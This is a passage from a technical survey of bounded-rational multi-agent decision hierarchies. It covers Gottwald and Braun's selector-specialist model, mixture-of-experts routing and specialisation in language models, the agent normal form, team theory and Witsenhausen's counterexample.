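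If both specialists start with a prior of 0.5, however, they never diverge. Their effective utilities are equal for every call, so they cancel from the selector's formula and leave P₁(x|w) = q₁(x). Both specialists then receive the same mix of calls and make the same update, so they remain identical in every later round. Each gives the right answer to 73% of callers, and the free energy stays at 0.62, below the 0.86 that the same employees could reach.

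The symmetric arrangement is fragile, however. Near it, one round multiplies a very small difference between the specialists' priors by about

1 + tanh²(β₂/2) · (β₁/β₂ − 1)

For the prices above, the factor is 1.85, so almost any accidental difference between the specialists grows. Swapping the two prices gives a factor of 0.22, and the specialists become more alike. The factor exceeds one only if information has a lower price for the selector than for the specialists. Genewein and colleagues found the same condition for a division of labour between selector and specialists.

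It also matters whether the initial difference is in the selector or the specialists. If the selector starts out favouring one specialist for billing calls, but the specialists are identical and respond the same way to every call, the selector's first update erases that preference. This happens because Gottwald and Braun's algorithm updates the selector before the specialists. If the specialists were updated first, they would adapt to the different calls they receive and begin to differ.

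### Local optima

For a single agent, repeated updates of posterior and prior lead to a unique maximum. Gottwald and Braun credit the convergence proof to Csiszár and Tusnády. With several agents, the free energy must converge because no update can lower it and it can never exceed the highest utility, but it may not converge to the best possible value. Genewein and colleagues had no proof of convergence for their hierarchies and found that the results sometimes depended on the starting point. For instance, when information processing was penalised slightly less for the specialists than for the selector, their procedure stopped at solutions that divided the work between the levels, although leaving everything to the specialists would have been better.

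A line can also reach a stable but inferior arrangement. In the example with four equally common kinds of call (billing questions and faults, each from households and businesses), let an answer on the right topic for the wrong type of customer have a utility of ½. The selector's information carries almost no penalty, and there are two specialists, each with β = 1. If they divide the calls by topic, the free energy is 0.78, because a specialist's mistakes still have some utility. If they divide the calls by type of customer, it is 0.62.

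Once the second division is in place, no employee has a reason to leave it. A business billing call is worth 0.62 with the business specialist and only 0.28 with the household specialist, who has never learned the business answers. The specialists already have the best policies for the calls they receive. To reach the better division, the selector would have to swap two kinds of call between the specialists while they learned new answers. The algorithm cannot do this because it changes one step at a time.

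Gottwald and Braun report that the starting point had a negligible effect on performance averaged over many conditions, but they recommend several runs when directly comparing two arrangements. A similar problem occurs in game theory, where each agent's choice can be the best response to the others' choices even though the combination is not the best overall.

### What the derivation requires

In Gottwald and Braun's model, information flows only from earlier steps to later ones, so a specialist cannot return a call to the first desk with a question. A modeller could add steps to represent a fixed number of exchanges, but not an open-ended conversation. Every call must also pass through all the steps, so the first employee cannot answer even an easy question without passing the call on.

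All the agents in Gottwald and Braun's model also serve the same utility function. Their effective utilities are derived from it and differ, as in the call centre, only because the agents sit at different places in the procedure. The two agencies in Milwaukee do not fit this model, since each judged the playgrounds by its own standard. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) instead starts with the effective utilities of individual agents. Each agent minimises its own free energy, the negative of which serves as its effective utility, and the theory then defines a collective free energy over coalitions of agents.

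The most demanding requirement for computing F₁ is knowing how often each kind of call occurs, what every answer is worth, and the policy, prior and price of every later agent. Genewein and colleagues point out that the calculation can be slow even for one agent, because it evaluates every combination of world state and action. Hihn and colleagues instead developed an online learning method for such hierarchies. An employee at the first desk could in principle learn each specialist's value from past calls, but the records would have to show how much effort each call took the specialist as well as whether the answer was right.

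### Active inference and fixed preferences

*Active inference*, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, also uses a quantity called free energy, but it represents an agent's goals as a *preference distribution*, which assigns high probability to the states or observations the agent wants. The agent uses a model of how the world produces observations to choose actions whose predicted results fit these preferences. In many versions, it also seeks information about the world.

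An agent that matches a preferred distribution can choose differently from one that maximises utility. Suppose a help line's preference distribution assigns 80% probability to a satisfied caller and 20% to a dissatisfied one. If the line minimises the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, it will choose a routine that satisfies 80% of callers over one that satisfies them all. It would choose the routine that satisfies every caller if it maximised the expected number of satisfied callers instead.

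Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, showed that an expected-utility agent with an information limit behaves like an active inference agent if it can fully observe the state of its environment, and slightly differently if it cannot. In Kuhn's derivation, the limit applies to the probabilities of future states, so the solution is a preference distribution that does not depend on the action taken.

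For a population of internal agents, the important difference is in the prior. Gottwald and Braun keep the utility function separate from the priors over actions, so the algorithm can adjust the priors and turn identical agents into specialists. They argue that active inference merges the two into one fixed, desired prior, which rules out this adjustment. They also found that researchers had proposed several ways to combine the preferences with the model of the world, and that these behaved very differently in simple simulations.

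Gottwald and Braun's algorithm computes the value of each intermediate output from the final utility and the costs of the later steps. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, by contrast, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) had to write intermediate goals into the agents' preferences. They note that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preference distribution. They compared four active inference agents navigating a grid, some with preferences only about the destination and others with preferences about the states along the way as well. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment.

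## Which divisions of labour work best, and what networks learn

The algorithm in the previous section finds the best policies for agents in a fixed arrangement. A manager with ten employees also has to choose the arrangement, and Gottwald and Braun compared the options by calculating the utility each achieves under the same limits. Their example of a call centre with 24 kinds of call shows why the best arrangement depends on how much each agent can process.

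### What sorting is worth

As before, the best answer to a call has a utility of 1, the other three from its subcategory 0.85, the other four from its topic 0.7, and all the rest 0. A centre that gives every caller the same answer averages (1 + 3 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.7)/24 ≈ 0.26. A centre that knows the topic of each call and has one standard answer per topic averages the same sum divided by 8 instead of 24, or about 0.79.

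| What the centre knows about a call | Information | Average utility | Gain per additional bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.26 | |
| Topic | 1.58 bits | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Subcategory | 2.58 bits | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Exact kind of call | 4.58 bits | 1 | 0.06 |

Finding the topic brings more than two thirds of the possible gain, so an arrangement works well mostly when it finds the topic reliably. Gottwald and Braun first gave one of the ten agents a limit of 1.6 bits and the others 0.1 bits each. A strict hierarchy, with one agent at the top, three in the middle and six at the bottom, suits these limits well. The top agent can identify the topic without error. A middle agent with 0.1 bits then finds the right subcategory for 68% of calls instead of half, which raises the average utility from 0.79 to about 0.83 before the bottom agents process anything.

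The main alternative, with two independent selectors and eight final agents, does worse under the same limits. The selector limited to 1.6 bits has only two outputs, so it can use at most 1 bit. The other selector has four outputs but is limited to 0.1 bits. Together they cannot identify the topic.

The order reverses if the first agent has 1 bit and the second 0.5. In the hierarchy, the top agent now finds the right topic for only 90% of calls, and the extra capacity goes to one middle agent who receives roughly a third of the calls. The two parallel selectors can both work on the topic. For example, one can use 0.92 bits to separate telephone calls from the rest, while the other uses its 0.5 bits to tell internet calls from television calls. Together they find the right topic for about 97% of calls.

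In a third set of limits, Gottwald and Braun gave the top agent 0.4 bits and the middle agents 2.6 bits each. Under these limits, the flexible hierarchy, in which every middle agent can reach all six final agents, does better than the strict one. Its best solution ignores the top agent, because 2.6 bits are enough for a middle agent to find the right subcategory directly. In the strict hierarchy, a middle agent chooses between two final agents, so it can use only 1 of its 2.6 bits and cannot correct a wrong topic.

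### Comparing all arrangements

Gottwald and Braun then compared all arrangements with up to three steps and ten agents. They used twelve utility functions, each with 20 world states and 20 actions. In some, every world state has its own right action, as in identifying an object. In others, many world states share a right action (a cook boils all vegetables) or one world state allows several right actions (a hand can grasp a cup in several ways). They tested each utility function with 20 sets of limits that gave every agent equal capacity, 39 that gave one agent more than the rest, and 89 that gave two agents more than the rest, for a total of 1,776 combinations.

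The arrangement with two parallel selectors and eight final agents won more of these combinations than any other and had the highest average score. Gottwald and Braun label it (2,4) with shape [1,1,(2,4)]. The 2 means that the first two steps both receive the world state and work independently, and the 4 means that both outputs select the final agent, which also receives the world state. The shape gives the number of agents at each step, with 2 × 4 at the last. (The paper's discussion misprints the type as (1,4), which is the strict hierarchy.)

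The two hierarchies with one, three and six agents were close behind on average. The strict hierarchy was a strong second when all agents had the same limit. When one agent had much more capacity than the others, it often did well as a selector for nine specialists or working alone.

One possible reason for the winner's success is that it divides the choices more finely. Gottwald and Braun count 2 + 4 + 20 options for its ten agents, or 2.6 each, against 3 + 6 + 20, or 2.9 each, in the hierarchies. It also has eight final agents instead of six, so each can concentrate on fewer actions. To measure this concentration, they define the *specialisation* of an agent with prior p and n options as

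S = 1 − H(p)/log₂ n

Here H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the prior, which is largest when all options are equally likely. An agent that uses all 24 answers equally often has a specialisation of 0. One that uses only the four answers of a subcategory, also equally often, has 1 − 2/4.58 ≈ 0.56. An agent that always gives the same answer has a specialisation of 1, even if that answer is wrong, because the measure describes only how narrow an agent's work is.

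The best arrangements ranked in almost the same order as the average specialisation of their final agents. But specialisation helped little without access to the world state. All the worst arrangements had at least one *bottleneck*, a step that receives only the outputs of other steps, and none of their final agents could observe the world state directly. In the call centre, for example, eight agents might listen to customers and report to one colleague who gives all the answers. If that colleague can process 0.1 bits, the answer carries at most 0.1 bits about the call, however carefully the others listened. The best arrangements had no bottlenecks, and the top six were all hierarchies with more agents at the end than at the start.

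Gottwald and Braun call this a rough explanation, because the best arrangement depends heavily on the exact limits. Most of their sets gave nearly all agents the same capacity, which favours arrangements that spread the choices evenly. The arrangements also differ in total capacity. With a limit of 1 bit per agent, a single agent has 1 bit for each decision, while the winning arrangement has up to 3. The comparison therefore does not show that ten agents would do better than one with the same total capacity.

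### Learning the division by trial and error

The online method of Hihn and colleagues trains a selector and several experts from experience, without the complete table of utilities and frequencies that these calculations need. The selector is a neural network that gives each expert a probability. The experts are deliberately simple: each is *linear*, so its response is a weighted sum of its inputs. In the version for control problems, training repeats the following steps:

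1. The selector draws an expert for the current situation, and the expert acts.
2. The program records the reward and subtracts the priced cost of the expert's departure from its prior.
3. If the result is better than a separate network predicted, the selector becomes more likely to choose that expert in similar situations. The expert likewise becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than expected.
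4. Each prior moves one hundredth of the way towards the latest posterior.

The selector and the experts take turns learning, with one side fixed while the other updates. Over time the priors approach the theoretically optimal averages, and the selector learns each expert's value net of effort without knowing the utility function in advance.

Hihn and colleagues tested the method on problems that one linear expert cannot solve. In three artificial classification tasks and one regression task, the selector divided the inputs into regions where a straight line was enough. Classification accuracy rose as they added experts.

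They also had the system learn to hold a quantity near zero when the same control signal pushes it in opposite directions on the two sides of zero. An engineer who knows the equations can design a separate controller for each side, with strengths of 11.05 and −11.05. Without the equations, the system learned strengths of 9.99 and −9.71 and divided the work almost evenly. The selector transmitted about 0.85 bits, close to the 1 bit that a perfect choice between two equally busy experts requires. The total cost was 934, against 1,004 for the engineer's design, but such a small advantage may be due to random noise in the simulation.

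The hardest task was to swing up and balance a double pendulum by applying force at its central joint. Hihn and colleagues provided five experts, but three were enough. One mostly pushed left, one mostly pushed right and one mostly applied no force, while the other two overlapped with these. Gottwald and Braun's rule would still count five agents at this step. During training, the experts came to use less information and the selector more. The group eventually matched a controller made of ordinary multi-layer networks, which a single linear expert could not do. However, much of this performance is due to the selector, which is itself a neural network and can draw boundaries that no linear expert could.

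### Experts that protect old skills

A division of labour can also help a system that keeps learning new tasks. When a neural network trains on one task after another, it tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Hierarchically Structured Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*, Hihn and Braun (2022) built networks in which every layer has several experts and a gate that picks one for each input. With two experts in each of n layers, there are 2ⁿ paths through the network. Only the experts on the chosen path change, so a new task can leave the other experts intact.

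Here the prior has a different meaning. Each expert's prior is the probability distribution over its weights that it had after the earlier tasks. Training separately penalises an expert for moving far from this prior and the gate for changing its earlier choices. Hihn and Braun describe this as shifting the information cost from decision-making to learning.

They tested the networks on sequences of image tasks without telling them which task an image belonged to. The table shows the share of correct answers at the end.

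| Sequence of tasks | Ordinary network | Gate and experts | Gate and experts, rehearsing generated images | Ordinary network retrained on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, with the pixels rearranged for each task | 17.3% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Photographs, five tasks with two classes each | 66.6% | 78.4% | 81.0% | 80.4% |
| Photographs, ten tasks with ten classes each | 19.8% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 52.3% |

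The method was competitive but not always the best. Hihn and Braun list another approach that reached 86.7% on the five photograph tasks. They also trained a controller on five simulated robots in turn. It kept more of its earlier skills than two established methods did, even though those methods received information about the current task. The established methods learned to control each new robot better but then forgot how. The controller forgot less with four experts per layer than with one or two.

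These difficulties resemble those of the identical specialists in the previous section, which never learned to differ. In simple test problems, Hihn and Braun found that experts divided the work better if they started out different enough. Larger networks become unstable with such a start, so Hihn and Braun added a reward for keeping the experts' weights apart. They also removed *load balancing*, a common training penalty that pushes the gate to use all experts equally often, because they saw an equal load as incompatible with specialization. Large language models with experts usually keep some form of load balancing.

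### Routing in language models

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, a list of numbers called the *hidden state* represents a token in its context. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of small networks, the experts, and a *router* that gives each expert a score based on the hidden state. The experts with the highest scores process the hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per layer for each token. Because only a few experts run for each token, the model can have many parameters but need only a fraction of the computation that using all of them would take.

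Khalesi and Deylam Salehi (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts under Finite-Rate Gating*, describe a router much as Gottwald and Braun describe a selector. They treat the choice of expert X as a message about the input W and look for the router that minimises

expected loss + λ I(W;X)

This is the selector's problem when the experts are fixed and their own work is not penalised. Deylam Salehi (2026), in *Expert Routing for Communication-Efficient MoE via Finite Expert Banks*, used a Blahut–Arimoto procedure to trace how accuracy depends on the router's information in a small set of image classifiers.

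Language models do not normally train with this penalty. The usual objective combines prediction error with a load-balancing term and a term that restrains the router's scores. Load balancing has the opposite effect to the penalty. If a router always sends the same hidden state to the same single expert, I(W;X) equals the entropy of expert use, which is highest when all experts are used equally often. For 128 experts, the maximum is 7 bits per token at each layer.

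Routers seem to use a lot of information. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured the variety of paths that about 7 million tokens took through a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. With independent routers, the entropy of the paths was 22.20 bits. A sample of that size could show at most about 22.7 bits, even if every token took a different path, so the true entropy may be much higher.

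### What the experts specialise in

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found that the experts in a standard model specialised in features such as prepositions and punctuation, not in subjects such as medicine or mathematics. Every subject needs those features, so it is hard to shrink the model for someone who needs only mathematics by deleting the less relevant experts. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a chosen subject, the model's scores on tests in that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, and keeping only an eighth lowered them by about 15.

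Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach a different conclusion. They used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from texts in which those experts were highly active, then checked the descriptions on new texts. They found that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Such a task may occur in only one subject, but the expert does not cover the whole subject.

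*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that one expert usually has many unrelated tasks. For each expert, the paper identified the 20 features of the hidden state that best predicted its use, and it grouped all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have its 20 features in one cluster. In the layers examined, an expert's features were spread over an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, two openly available models. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the features had only a little in common. Part of the disagreement may come from the methods, since an expert can be chosen for many reasons and still have its largest effect in a few kinds of text.

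Lasy and colleagues give two explanations for such mixed workloads. Unrelated tasks rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Also, when a training batch contains only a few documents, the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to spread their tokens over all experts, even if the documents are about the same subject. This supports Hihn and Braun's decision to remove the penalty, but *EMO* offers another solution. It makes the router choose all experts for a document from a shared pool, and applies load balancing across many documents at once. The complete model performed about as well as the standard one, and lost only about 1 percentage point when Wang and colleagues kept a quarter of its experts. Its groups of experts specialised in subjects such as mathematics and code. Standard models therefore lack subject specialists because of how they are trained,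 not because routing prevents them.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons inside the experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each of nine kinds of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Standard models therefore do have neurons that specialise in particular kinds of text, but these neurons are spread over experts that also process other kinds. Routers send more of each kind of text to the experts that have more than their share of its neurons. These experts' share of its tokens was 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of other tokens.

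The router may explain little of this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so tokens with similar hidden states must go to similar experts. On this view, the specialisation comes from how the model represents text. They also found that the expert patterns of two models answering the same question were no more alike than the patterns for two different questions.

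Even when subjects are clearly defined, it can be unclear which one a token belongs to. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) used Wikipedia articles in languages with different scripts to make the right group obvious for most tokens. But digits, punctuation and names appeared in every language, and a classifier trained to identify a token's language was right only 79% of the time.

### What the choice of expert changes

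These studies mostly record which experts a model uses. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether the choice matters by changing it. They raised the scores of chosen experts across many layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, without editing the hidden state that entered each expert. When a colon in program code took the path that the model normally uses for a colon in a clock time, the model wrote digits instead of code. Their share of its output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path.

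The subject of the text was harder to change. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was still under 1% and the text barely changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits were easier because once the model has written one, more become likely. Changing only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. The experiments also gave the chosen experts a weight of about 0.96 instead of the usual 0.42. At close to normal weight, the religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.5 times its usual level.

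Most experts seem replaceable for most tokens, but a few choices of expert matter a great deal. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the experts active for a token from a single layer of OLMoE. The median prediction error rose by less than 0.02 nats, so the correct token typically became about 2% less likely. In the deepest layer tested, however, the correct token became at least 14 times less likely in one case out of twenty. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing a single expert cut the probability that "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" continued with "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

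### Is a routed expert an internal agent?

The experts that Hihn and colleagues trained meet Gottwald and Braun's criterion for internal agents, because each has its own prior over actions and the selector picks one at a time. A language model's router also resembles a selector, because it determines which weights process the hidden state. The experts receive that hidden state directly, as in the parallel case.

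The resemblance weakens at the expert's output. An expert in a language model adds a list of numbers to the hidden state, which the model turns into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. A single expert therefore has no policy of its own, either before or after it processes the input. A modeller could treat each possible set of chosen experts as one value of the selector, but a layer that chooses eight experts out of 128 would then have an absurd number of agents, about 1.4 trillion.

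The limits also differ. Experts have separate weights, so one cannot use another's spare memory, and a limit like this can justify counting them as several agents. But every expert does the same amount of computation for every token, and training does not penalize an expert for departing from a habitual response, so nothing in the model corresponds to an expert's β. Training all experts on the same prediction error does not rule out treating them as separate agents, because Gottwald and Braun's agents also share a utility function.

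A selector also needs information about how good each expert is. Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, argues that standard routers lack this information because they have no memory of earlier tokens and no record of which experts have been reliable. In a small experiment with four experts, the text switched domains and the router had to choose the new domain's expert one step in advance. A standard router gave that expert a probability of 0.6%, while one with a memory and a prediction of the next input gave it 75%. Wong derives these additions loosely from the free energy of active inference, not from the utility with an information-processing penalty that Gottwald and Braun use. The objection is also weaker for full language models, whose hidden states already contain information about earlier tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" goes to different experts in later layers depending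 on whether the text is about everyday life or programming.

A group of experts is a better candidate for an internal agent than a single expert. A quarter of EMO's experts can work as a complete language model on one subject. Such a group produces probabilities for the next token, has its own weights, and can use its average output over the texts it handles as its prior. But the groups overlap, and EMO works with groups of many sizes, so the number of internal agents still depends on how the modeller groups the experts.

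## One agent for each information set

Gottwald and Braun count agents by their priors, so the number depends on what each part of the player expects before it processes an input. A method from game theory needs no priors. It assigns each information set its own agent, who controls only the choice made there. Each agent receives the player's payoff.

The idea of one agent per information set goes back to Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper on games and information. In a decision tree, a strategy has to prescribe the same action at all points that the player cannot tell apart. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, note that Kuhn mentioned these agents only to "personalize the interpretation", and that they were not central to his theory.

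They became central when, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) looked for a way to exclude strategies with bad instructions for parts of the game that play never reaches. The usual table of complete strategies, the *normal form*, does not show which parts those are, so Selten introduced the "agent normal form", or agent form, for games with perfect recall. In the help line with two kinds of call and two keys, the employee who presses the key has an information set for each kind of call, and the colleague who sees only the key has one for each key. The agent form therefore has four agents, two of whom act in any one call.

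### Agents before trees

In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed the *intrinsic model*, in which each agent has a set of possible actions and an *information field* containing every fact the agent can observe before acting. A *configuration* combines one state of the world with one action for every agent. If there are finitely many configurations, an information field divides them into groups. The agent cannot tell apart configurations in the same group, so its strategy must choose the same action for all of them.

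The help line has eight configurations, one for each combination of two calls, two keys and two answers. The colleague who answers can sort them only by key, which gives two groups. Witsenhausen's model treats this colleague as one agent with two groups, whereas the agent form has two agents, one for each group.

This difference in number does not affect which arrangements are stable. The colleague sees only one of the two keys in any call, so the answer to key 1 cannot change the value of the answer to key 2. If changing both answers would help, changing at least one alone would help too. Splitting a player affects stability only when it separates choices that can occur in the same run of the procedure.

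In this model, a player has perfect recall if each of the player's agents knows everything that player's previous agent knew, and what that agent did.

A tree fixes the order of events first and adds information afterwards. The intrinsic model needs no order, so the modeller does not have to decide which of two employees acting simultaneously comes first. But without a fixed order, a combination of strategies may lead to more than one outcome, or to none. If two agents each see the other's action, two outcomes are possible when both copy it, and none when one copies and the other does the opposite. Witsenhausen therefore required exactly one outcome for every state of the world and every combination of strategies, a property that Heymann and colleagues call *playability*.

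Even a playable model can be impossible to carry out. In an example by Heymann and colleagues, three people sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each reaches left or right, and when two hands meet, the third person hears a clap. Every combination of strategies has exactly one consistent outcome, but nobody can reach out before knowing whether the other two clapped, so nobody can start. Witsenhausen's further condition of *causality* excludes such cases.

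The original intrinsic model has no players or preferences. Heymann and colleagues add them by defining a player as a set of agents with a preference over outcomes. The same agents with the same information can therefore make up one player or several, depending on how the modeller groups them. All of a player's agents share one payoff, which may differ from the payoffs of other players.

### Two stable mistakes

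Even with a shared payoff, agents who each make the best choice available to them can produce a poor result together. Suppose two agents each choose A or B without seeing what the other does. The player earns 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If both choose A, neither has a reason to switch, since switching alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. A is an agent's best choice whenever the other chooses A with probability above ⅔.

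Gradual change does not help either. If the agents choose B with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

u = 1 − p − q + 3pq

When both probabilities rise together from zero, the payoff falls from 1 to ⅔ before it climbs to 2.

Berker and colleagues use a method from the study of multiplayer games to find a minimum payoff for stable arrangements. In this example, the payoff would be 2q if the first agent switched to B for certain and 2p if the second did, which is p + q on average. In a stable arrangement neither switch raises the payoff u, so u is at least p + q. The formula for u implies that p + q is at least 1 − u, so every stable arrangement earns at least ½. The worst one earns ⅔, with each agent choosing A two thirds of the time.

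A different failure can occur when one agent acts before another. An upstream agent can stop, which earns 1, or pass to a downstream agent, who can earn 2 or 0. If the downstream agent plans to take the option that earns 0, the upstream agent is right to stop. The downstream agent then never gets a turn, so its bad plan doesn't affect the payoff. The player earns 1, and no single agent can improve on that. The same thing happens on a help line if the selector sends no calls to a specialist because that specialist would give poor answers.

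The player has perfect recall in this example, and more information can create the problem. Suppose that two steps each choose left or right. Choosing left twice earns 1, right and then left earns 0.01, and any other combination earns 0. If the later step cannot see the earlier choice, its best choice is always left, so the earlier step also chooses left and the player earns 1. If the later step can see the earlier choice, it may plan to choose right after left and left after right. The earlier step then does best to choose right, and the player earns 0.01. Berker and colleagues use a game of this kind to show that giving a player perfect recall can reduce its payoff in the worst stable arrangement to almost nothing.

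### Repairing the failures

Requiring a good choice at every information set, including those that play does not reach, fixes the stop-or-pass failure. Selten did this by considering small mistakes. If the upstream agent passes by accident with a small probability δ, the downstream agent's bad plan loses 2δ on average. This average loss approaches zero as δ shrinks, but the loss per turn the downstream agent gets stays at 2δ/δ = 2.

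Berker and colleagues turn this calculation into a general test. They give every action at least a tiny probability, then divide the gain from changing the strategy at one information set by the probability of reaching that set. A strategy passes if these adjusted gains vanish as the minimum probability approaches zero. For a single player with perfect recall, only optimal strategies pass.

The test does not rule out both agents choosing A in the other example, because play reaches both of them and A remains the best response to an agent that almost always chooses A. Letting the later agent see the earlier choice is not enough by itself either, because the later agent might plan to choose A whatever it sees. The earlier agent would then lose by choosing B, so it never does, and the later agent never faces the case in which its plan is a mistake. Only the two remedies together guarantee the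 better result. The table shows what the player can earn in stable arrangements without randomisation.

| | Good choices required only where play goes | Good choices required everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Later agent cannot see the earlier choice | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Later agent sees the earlier choice | 1 or 2 | 2 |

The combination works because a player with perfect recall can settle its last choices first and work backwards. At each information set, it knows its own earlier choices, so the probabilities of the points in that set do not depend on what it had planned to do. Without perfect recall this method fails, as in the help line, where neither desk's strategy can be settled before the other's. Recovering only some of the forgotten information may not help. Berker and colleagues show a game in which doing so adds a worse arrangement that still passes their test.

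The player can also avoid both failures by choosing the whole strategy at once. It would compare the four combinations of A and B and select B for both agents, even though neither agent sees the other. This strategy is ex ante optimal, and no agent has a reason to deviate from it, because any change by one agent also changes the whole strategy.

Planning can fully replace memory in some procedures. Berker and colleagues proved that in games without chance events, where play never returns to the same information set, a player who chooses the whole strategy at once loses nothing by forgetting. With chance events, forgetting can hurt the player. In one of their examples, an option is picked at random, and the player has to name it twice but has forgotten everything by the second time. With ten equally likely options, the best plan succeeds 10% of the time, while a player with perfect recall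 always succeeds.

How well the agent form describes a player therefore depends on whether the player can plan its future actions. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) assume that a player can reconsider only its current action, and they acknowledge that this suits a player less well if it has more control over its future actions. They mention the economist Ariel Rubinstein's game about a password, in which an arguably unrealistic arrangement is stable when the player is split. The split is more natural for another player they describe, an organisation whose members want the same thing but cannot coordinate or communicate.

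### When individual improvements are enough

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such organisations as *teams*, whose members have different information but a common payoff. Team theorists call a set of strategies *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the result by changing only their own strategy, and *team optimal* if no joint change can improve it. Both agents choosing A is person-by-person optimal but not team optimal. The same is true of the help line that got stuck dividing calls by customer type instead of topic.

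Radner found conditions under which the two kinds of optimality agree. His theorem, restated in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), applies to *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. The team's cost must be convex and differentiable in all the members' actions together. *Convex* means that the cost halfway between two combinations of actions is never above the average of their costs, so if no small change improves a combination, no other combination is better. *Differentiable* means that the cost function has no sharp creases. Radner also needed a technical condition, which later researchers relaxed.

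Creases matter even if there is only one valley. Suppose that two desks open x and y hours after eight o'clock, and the cost is

2|x − y| + |x + y − 2|

If both desks open at eight, the cost is 2. If only one opens an hour later, the mismatch adds 2 and the later opening saves 1. If both open an hour later, the cost is zero. The cost is convex, but it has a crease along x = y, where the desks open at the same time, so neither desk can lower the cost by changing its time alone. Replacing the absolute values with squares removes the crease, and the only person-by-person optimum is then for both desks to open at nine.

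The choice between A and B does not meet Radner's conditions, because its payoff has two peaks. Researchers have found weaker conditions for other teams. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) shows that the cost need not be convex in every state of the world if its average, given the team's information, is convex. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) gives convexity conditions under which person-by-person optimality implies team optimality in a class of continuous-time systems.

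### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Convexity in the actions is not enough if one member's action affects what another member observes. Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a problem that has only two steps. A random position X₀ on a line has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. One controller, the mover, sees X₀ exactly and shifts it by U₁ to X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The other, the estimator, sees X₁ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 and makes an estimate U₂. They jointly minimise

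k² E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²]

where k² is the price of moving. The system is linear, the noise is normal and the cost is quadratic. In problems of this type, the best strategies are linear if every step has all the information from the steps before it, which Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, calls a *classical information pattern*. Here the estimator does not know X₀. If it did, the mover could leave the position alone, the estimator could report X₀, and the cost would be zero.

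Witsenhausen's own example has σ = 5 and k = 0.2. No pair of linear strategies has a cost below about 0.96. One way to reach that figure is for the mover to multiply the position by 0.96 and for the estimator to multiply its observation by 0.96. It is much better for the mover to shift every positive position to 4 and every negative one to −4. This takes more effort, but the estimator can then almost always tell from the sign of its observation where the position is. Combining the two approaches gives these costs:

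| | Estimator multiplies by 0.96 | Estimator guesses 4 or −4 by sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Mover multiplies by 0.96** | 0.96 | 9.0 |
| **Mover shifts to 4 or −4** | 1.31 | 0.37 |

The table has the same structure as the choice between A and B. If one agent switches alone, the cost rises, but if both switch, it falls by more than half. The linear pair is person-by-person optimal among all strategies, not just those in the table. If the mover multiplies X₀ by a constant, X₁ is normally distributed and the best estimate is a multiple of the observation. If the estimator multiplies the observation by a constant, the mover has a quadratic problem for each X₀, and the solution is a multiple of X₀.

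The better pair works because the mover's action also sends a message, which control theorists call *signalling*. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core of the problem remains even with a separate channel for messages. In versions with bounded noise and with an adversary, they also found that strategies that shift positions to a limited set of points can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. However, Rotkowitz showed that linear strategies are optimal if the aim is to limit the worst ratio of output to disturbance instead of the average cost.

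Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when linear strategies are best for the original cost. If σ is at most ½, they are best at any positive price of moving. For larger σ, they are best only if k is at least

(2 − q)√(1 − q²)

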